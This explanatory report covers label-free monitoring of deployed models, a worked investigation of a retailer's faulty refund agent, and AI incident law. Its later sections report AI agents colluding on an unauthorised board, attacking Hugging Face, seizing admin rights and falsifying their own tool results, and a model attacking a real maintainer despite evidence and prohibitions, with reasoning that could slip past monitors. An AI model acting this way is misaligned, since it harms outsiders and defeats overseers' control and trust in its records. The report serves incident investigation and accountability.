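A change in the inputs matters more if the model hasn't learned how to handle the new cases. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this called D3M, which relies on the fact that many slightly different models can fit the same training data. These models mostly agree on familiar cases, where the data constrains their answers, but may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

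The method has three steps:

1. **Train.** The researchers train the model so that its last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of one fixed set. Drawing from that range gives many alternative sets of predictions.
2. **Calibrate.** They take a batch of familiar cases that the model did not train on, and measure how often each alternative set differs from the model's main prediction. They keep the highest disagreement rate and repeat this with many batches.
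3. **Deploy.** They calculate the highest disagreement rate for a batch of new cases in the same way. If it is above the 90th percentile of the familiar batches, they raise an alarm.

The steps after training need no labels, and the last one doesn't need the training data, which a company may have to delete for privacy reasons. Using the 90th percentile means about 10% of familiar batches would cause a false alarm.

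Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where the model was known to perform worse on the new cases. The table shows how often it raised an alarm:

| New cases | Batch of 10 | Batch of 20 | Batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| A newly collected set of photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |

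The heart-disease results varied so much between runs that the drop at 20 cases may be due to chance. An older method, Detectron, did better in most of these tests, with 82% on the heart-disease records and 83% on the photographs at 50 cases. It needs the original training data and has to adjust a model for each new batch, so it takes more computation.

D3M also raised few false alarms when it monitored a model that predicted whether a hospital patient would die within 14 days. The model was trained on records from before 2018, and its performance barely changed in later years. When the researchers instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more patients of other ages, its performance fell. D3M detected the drop, as did the methods they compared it with.

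The mathematical guarantee assumes that the right answer for a given case has not changed. Even then, performance can fall without any rise in the highest disagreement rate. When that happens, the method detects the drop little more often than it raises false alarms. Better training of the original model makes this less likely.

A retailer that rents its AI model can't retrain the last layer, but it can compare two versions of its own agent. Suppose it runs 400 of the week 9 claims under instructions 14 and 15. Each verdict is either to pay or to refuse, so whenever the two versions differ, exactly one of them is right. The gap in accuracy between them can't be larger than the share of claims on which they differ:

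```
|accuracy under 14 − accuracy under 15| ≤ share of claims decided differently
```

If the two versions differed on 1% of the claims, the new instruction could have lowered accuracy on the claims by at most one percentage point. In week 9 the versions should differ on at least 4%, or about 16 claims. Employees could review those 16 claims in 80 minutes and see which version was usually right. They couldn't use this comparison to detect a change that affects both versions equally, such as a fault on the model supplier's servers.

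### Solozobov's test on card payments

In April 2026 Solozobov tested how well label-free signals detect different kinds of drift. The data were 590,540 real online card transactions over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then altered the five remaining 30-day periods in three ways and monitored the model's inputs, scores and uncertainty.

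| Type of drift | Change to the inputs | Change to the labels | Periods detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | Increasing random noise in three features | None | 5 of 5 |
| Mixed drift | Increasing random noise | 3% to 30% of labels flipped | 5 of 5 |
| Concept drift | None | A growing share of frauds relabelled as legitimate | 0 of 5 |

By the last period of the concept drift test, the share of transactions labelled fraudulent had fallen to 0.2%. The signals were the same as without the drift, but the model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, was 0.008 instead of 0.142.

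Detecting drift also didn't mean that the model had become worse. In the first period with input drift, the F1 score was 0.179, almost the same as the 0.178 without drift, yet detecting drift in that period still counted as a success.

The perfect detection rates call for some caution. Solozobov counted a drift as detected if a combined score differed by more than 0.05 from the score for the same period without drift. A company in normal operation has no drift-free version of the period to compare with. The concept drift result was certain in advance, because Solozobov changed only the labels and none of the monitors used them. The test covered only three of the seven kinds of signal Solozobov describes, and left out disagreement between models.

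Solozobov separately simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days, using a score from 0 to 1 for how well the available evidence supports a judgement about the system. Between day 30 and day 180, the score fell from 0.51 to 0.04 without drift and from 0.42 to 0.01 with concept drift. Solozobov chose the decay rates behind these figures, such as a half-life of about 35 days for the freshness of evidence, so the figures are illustrations rather than measurements of how evidence ages.

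Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, found the same limitation in a different setting. Their model used a survey of technology workers to predict who had sought treatment for a mental-health condition. In simulated data, they gradually weakened the link between treatment and how much a person's condition interfered with work, while leaving the answers to the other questions unchanged. The share of the model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%. Two of the three kinds of monitor they tried gave no warning from the inputs, and the third raised occasional alarms unrelated to the size of the drift.

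### Why unchanged inputs hide a change in the right answers

No cleverer monitor could have passed the concept drift test. Suppose a new law gives customers 60 days instead of 30 to report damage, and nobody updates the refund policy. Customers who haven't heard about the law send the same claims as before, and the agent wrongly refuses those that arrive after day 30. Now compare this with a week in which the law didn't change. The claims are the same, so a monitor that receives only claims gets the same data in both weeks and must respond in the same way:

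```
chance of an alarm when the right answers have changed
  = chance of an alarm when nothing has changed
```

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore catch 5% of such changes, by chance. Making it more sensitive would raise both rates equally, and giving it more claims would leave them equal. In this example, the agent's verdicts and confidence are also the same in both weeks, so giving the monitor that data would not help.

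The week 9 fault is easier to detect because the agent's behaviour changes while the law and the policy stay the same. A monitor that receives only the claims still can't detect it, for the reason above. But a monitor that also receives the verdicts might detect that the agent has begun to deny more claims in which the courier reported damage. That would be a reason to review those denials, though it wouldn't establish which verdicts were wrong.

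To detect a change in the right answers, the retailer needs some information about outcomes, and the first labels to arrive can provide it. If the 1,080 errors that the retailer knows of 30 days after week 9 are the usual 60%, it can estimate the total:

```
1,080 / 0.60 = 1,800 errors, or 9% of claims
```

This assumes that errors are still discovered at the usual speed. If a postal strike delayed returned parcels and the retailer discovered only half the errors within 30 days, it would know of 900 and estimate an error rate of 7.5%. Solozobov adds that the earliest labels may not be typical, since some frauds are easier to notice than others.

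### Using the signals to bring reviews forward

The signals can't establish that accuracy has fallen, so they are best used to decide which claims people should check next. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes an automatic way to do this. The method estimates a model's performance without labels and calculates the estimate's uncertainty. When the uncertainty passes a threshold, the method gets true labels for the cases that add most to it. According to Solozobov, the method relies on gradual change and can fail when the right answers change abruptly.

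The retailer could use a simpler rule:

| What changes | Claims to review first |
|---|---|
| Average confidence falls | Those with the lowest confidence |
| The stability index rises | Types that have become more common |
| Two versions of the agent disagree | Those they decide differently |
| More customers complain | Recent decisions of the kind they complain about |

Starting a review one day sooner prevents about 114 errors if the fault is as serious as the one in week 9 and the retailer corrects it at once. The extra reviews should supplement the weekly random sample. If they replaced it, the retailer would miss errors among claims that look normal, including those caused by concept drift. Analysts must weight the extra claims correctly or leave them out of the accuracy figure.

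The random sample is still needed in weeks without any signal. Solozobov recommends checking against real outcomes at intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence that a company can tolerate. If the retailer could accept at most 1,600 extra errors from a fault like the one in week 9, it would need to review claims and respond within two weeks.

Companies that wait a long time for outcomes may still want to show managers an estimate of accuracy. The estimate should have its own chart, with a title such as "expected accuracy if confidence is still calibrated" and the date when someone last checked the calibration. As labels arrive, the company can add the measured accuracy for each past cohort so managers can see how far off earlier estimates were.

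The estimate should never fill a gap in the accuracy series. In week 9, the estimate was 95.6%, while reviews found 91.5%. Using the estimate could also prevent the cumulative-sum alarm from triggering. An accuracy of 95.6% implies 17.6 errors in 400 claims, which is 9.7 below the chart's reference value of 27.3. If reviewers were away in week 10 and someone entered the estimate instead, the running total would fall from 6.7 to zero, erasing the evidence from week 9.

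## Using the records to investigate failures and assign responsibility

In the refund example, the cumulative-sum chart signals a problem at the end of week 10, two weeks after version 15 of the instruction went live. On Monday 16 March a manager restores version 14. That stops the extra errors, but the retailer still has to find out what caused them, pay the customers it wrongly refused and decide who was responsible.

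### An investigation in seven steps

| Step | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| Preserve the log | Pauses deletion, copies the log to storage that the refunds team can't edit, and asks the courier and the software firm to keep their records too |
| Verify it | Checks the hash chain, then looks in the log for 100 random payments from the payment provider's statement |
| Build the timeline | Puts the release, the decisions, the alarm and the restoration in order |
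| Identify the versions in force | Compares records from weeks 8 and 9, and finds that only the instruction differs |
| Find everyone affected | Searches for version 15, which returns 40,000 decisions |
| Test the suspected cause | Reruns past claims under both instructions |
| Correct the decisions | Pays the customers it wrongly refused, and links each correction to the original record |

The retailer should also keep both versions of the instruction and, if the supplier allows it, access to the same release of the AI model, because they are necessary for the reruns.

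If the log contains all 100 of the sampled payments, probably fewer than 3% of all payments are missing from it.

At an error rate of 9%, about 3,600 of the 40,000 decisions are wrong, but version 15 did not cause all of them. If its extra errors are half approvals and half denials, they divide like this:

| | Errors the agent would have made anyway | Extra errors under version 15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
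| Wrong approvals | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| Wrong denials | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,600 | 3,600 |

At five minutes a claim, employees would need about 3,300 hours to review all 40,000 decisions. They could instead rerun every claim under version 14 and review only those that come out differently. Reviewing the 1,600 extra errors would take about 130 hours, plus some time for the few claims that differ by chance. But this would miss the 400 customers whom both versions wrongly refuse. Reviewing all 8,000 denials would find them and take about 670 hours. The retailer could start with the claims that come out differently, because they are the most likely to be wrong, and then review the remaining denials.

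Anthropic used a similar two-stage search after four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet by mistake during the company's cybersecurity tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Such a search misses any incident that the first scan fails to flag.

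The retailer will probably write off most of the wrong approvals, since recovering £20 may cost more than £20, but it should still label them as errors.

### Reading the record and rerunning the claim

An investigator can learn from a single reading of the kettle record that the agent denied the claim at 14:02 on 3 March under version 15. Rerunning the agent is useful for finding out what it tends to do when it receives the same information.

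Rerunning the same claim can produce different results, even at temperature 0. The supplier's servers may group requests differently from one moment to the next, and a tiny rounding difference can change one word and everything after it. Suppose the agent would deny the kettle claim half the time under any instruction. If the retailer ran the claim once under each version, it would have a one in four chance of seeing a denial under version 15 and a payment under version 14, and could wrongly conclude that the instruction made the difference.

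A causal claim therefore needs many runs with one factor changed at a time. The retailer might get these results from 50 runs in each condition:

| Instruction | Courier's note about the crushed box | Denials in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Version 15 | Included | 46 |
| Version 14 | Included | 4 |
| Version 15 with the dropped sentence restored | Included | 5 |
| Version 15 | Removed | 45 |
| Version 14 | Removed | 46 |

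With the note included, version 15 raises the denial rate by 84 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Restoring the dropped sentence removes nearly all of the difference, so the cause is the loss of that sentence, not another edit in version 15. The last two rows show that the note changes the verdict under version 14, but under version 15 the agent decides as if the note were not there.

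The reruns have to use the saved tool results, because a fresh lookup of the courier's record could change a second factor.

These runs explain the kettle denial but not the fall in accuracy across all claims. To investigate that fall, the retailer can run 500 old claims with known answers under both versions. Suppose the agent gets 22 claims wrong only under version 15 and 2 wrong only under version 14. Accuracy is then 4 percentage points lower under version 15, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. Harder claims could explain the fall on the weekly chart, but they can't explain this difference because both versions decide the same claims.

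### From cause to responsibility

As the approval records show, the head of refunds waived the usual test before release, and the team then missed the 13 March deadline for running it. The retailer can estimate how much harm each lapse allowed by asking what would have happened without it:

```
test run before release on 2 March:     prevents all 1,600 extra errors
test run on 13 March, version 14
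restored the same morning:              prevents 3 days × 114 = about 340
```

The waiver therefore mattered much more than the missed deadline, assuming the test would have caught the fault. A test that finds a 4-point fall with a margin of 1.9 probably would have. The records don't show whether the waiver was reasonable, so investigators would have to ask the head of refunds what she knew at the time and why the release was urgent.

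### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the records on its premises. They spent six days there over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the evidence they had and what they could conclude from it.

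| Record | What it helped to establish | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| More than 70,000 messages and files from the main board | Which joint projects the agents pursued, and who assigned the work | Whether agents had altered any messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July |
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | Which agents joined the attack, and the reasons they gave | What happened in the missing parts of many transcripts |
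| Approximate start and end times for each transcript | The order of the main events | Exact times where the transcripts held few clues |

The messages were copied after a delay, so agents may have altered them first. OpenAI says that by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights that probably let them edit the board. METR thinks they probably did not change anything important, but it could not rule it out.

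METR also tested whether it had enough of the record. It first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew random messages from the board and tried to trace them to the agents that wrote them. It could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the attack, and OpenAI later found that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. After METR reported this limitation, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. METR then traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action in which an agent wrote them, and six of the other seven to an agent in the set. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

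The larger set changed the findings. METR learned only on its third visit that agents had falsified some of the tool results in their own transcripts. It found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of them. One transcript records "SPOOFTEST" as the result of a command that should have printed "REAL". Every case METR found was a small and obvious experiment, but a more careful falsification might leave no trace. A hash check would not have caught the cases METR found, because the entries were false from the start.

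The transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR used the clock times that agents happened to see and estimated the times in between. To check the method, it hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each one from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. METR would not have needed to do this if each entry had included a reliable time.

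Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The researchers could check only a small part of its work by hand.

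The investigators also could not rerun the incident, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind the other 95% of the agents after the attack. METR could report the motives that agents wrote down, which were mainly to learn how the test was scored, but could not test them. METR also suggests that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, which is plausible because the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. Confirming this would require running the same model on solvable tasks only.

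### UK AISI's reruns

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could rerun the model in its own case. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a test of models' hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes, the model targeted the maintainer of a real software project who had nothing to do with the test.

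In the reasoning recorded in the transcript, Mythos 5 called the maintainer a "persona", as if this person were a simulated part of the exercise. That belief seemed to explain the attack. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted the model from a point just before a key action. Long tasks exceed what a model can hold at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They ran the model 25 times at each level of added information, with another program simulating the tool results so that nothing reached the internet.

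With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. By the usual formulas, the true rate is probably at least 89% in the first condition and between 4% and 30% in the second. A mistake about who was real can't be the whole explanation, because the evidence that the maintainer was real made no visible difference and an explicit prohibition greatly reduced how often the model continued.

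Järviniemi and colleagues also stopped the model and asked it about the attack directly. After about four added statements, it usually answered that continuing would be harmful and outside the test's scope, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar gap. The gap depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. Asking the refund agent whether a courier's notes matter is therefore no substitute for running claims through it, because the agent might answer correctly and still ignore the notes.

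The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" because the model's bad arguments all supported carrying on. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation, although many human programmers keep such a file. Reasoning like this can also make monitoring less effective. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made the behaviour look justified.

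The researchers built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also recognised more often that someone was testing their conduct, so the lower figures may overstate the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because it wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

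The original summary described real people in words such as "persona" and "sim". The researchers replaced these with neutral terms before every experiment, so the reruns were not exact replays. They suspect that training rewarded the model for reasoning its way to finishing tasks, but they had no access to details of the training and call their evidence indirect. The reruns also could not show how to divide responsibility between the model's developer and its tester. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which Anthropic notes was standard in its tests at the time, and AISI deals with that decision in separate work on security.

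### Incident reports in California and New York

Both investigations began with an organisation's consent or its own records. California's SB 53 also already requires some developers to report incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027.

| | Usual deadline | If people are in imminent danger |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours |

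Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the California deadlines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, gives New York's 72-hour rule, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the state's 24-hour rule.

An early report can't contain much analysis. METR discovered the falsified tool results 17 days after its first visit began, longer than even California's deadline allows. New York allows for this by letting a developer amend a report about imminent danger when it learns more. A short deadline is still useful because an authority learns of the incident while the company can still preserve the records.

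New York requires little evidence in an initial incident report. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't require the developer to state which version was running, how many people were affected, or whether the log has been kept. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they will seldom have records to support their claims. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

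Neither law would apply to the refund fault, because both bind developers of the most powerful models, not the retailers that use them. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's definition of a critical safety incident covers model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control. The 1,200 customers whom the retailer wrongly refused refunds would have to rely on other rights.

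### Explanations for affected people in the EU

If the kettle customer lived in the EU, she could ask why the agent refused her claim. When a company makes a decision by automated means alone and it has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A refused refund arguably qualifies, because the customer loses money that the retailer owes her under a contract.

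The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person seeking the explanation.

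By that standard, the retailer could not answer the kettle customer by sending her version 15 of the instruction or all 11 steps of her claim. She would understand the agent's stated reason, that she had dropped the kettle, but it would not explain why the courier's evidence did not count. The retailer could give her a better answer by using the reruns to explain that the agent had a note that the box was crushed, but almost always refused the claim whether or not it saw the note. It can give that answer only until it deletes the content of her claim after 21 weeks.

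Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions. It covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, so it will have little effect until the postponed rules for those uses apply in December 2027. Neither right requires the company to look for other people with the same problem. The company could give the kettle customer a full explanation without contacting the other customers refused under version 15.

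### Whether logs produce accountability

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) argues that publishing a system's code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding its owner to account. It proposes that the owner commit to a decision rule in advance, using a cryptographic seal similar to a hash. The owner can later prove that a decision followed the sealed rule without revealing the rule. The retailer could not then pretend that version 14 had governed the kettle claim. But the proof would show only that the retailer had applied a faulty instruction consistently. The method also suits a fixed formula better than a language model whose answers vary from run to run.

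Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that records should cover the whole process, including how an organisation commissioned, built, used and investigated the system. They take the idea from administrative law, under which a court can review how a public body reached a decision. Such records would include the waiver, which does not appear in the agent's own steps. The approach works best where a reviewer has authority over the decision-maker, as a court has over a public body. A customer who has lost £38 may have no practical way to reach such a reviewer.

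*Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) takes this objection further, arguing that disclosure may change nothing if the people who receive it have no power to act. The METR investigation gives the objection some support. OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could examine, could redact anything not already public, and limited direct quotations from agents' reasoning to thirty. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for preventing another incident. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing. A reader commenting on the forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called for investigators to have the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has to accidents,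 and for laws forcing companies to submit to investigation after severe incidents.

The same case also shows that an investigator without legal powers can use disclosure to put pressure on a company. METR had offered to publish using the limited transcripts if it could describe what was missing, and OpenAI then produced a nearly complete set. This pressure depends on the company caring about its reputation and the investigator having an audience. It is also unlikely to reveal the deeper causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs produced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

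Legislators recognise that reports alone are not enough. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025), and the New York State Senate used nearly the same words in the RAISE Act. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) measured SB 53 against ten principles, including accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment.

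A log doesn't make anyone act, as the objection says, but without records even a court with full powers could not tell which of the 40,000 customers were wrongly refused because of version 15. Suppose half of the 1,200 wrongly refused customers appeal and the retailer pays them. The retailer could find the other 600 with the same log search, but they will be paid only if it chooses to run the search or somebody has the power to order it to.
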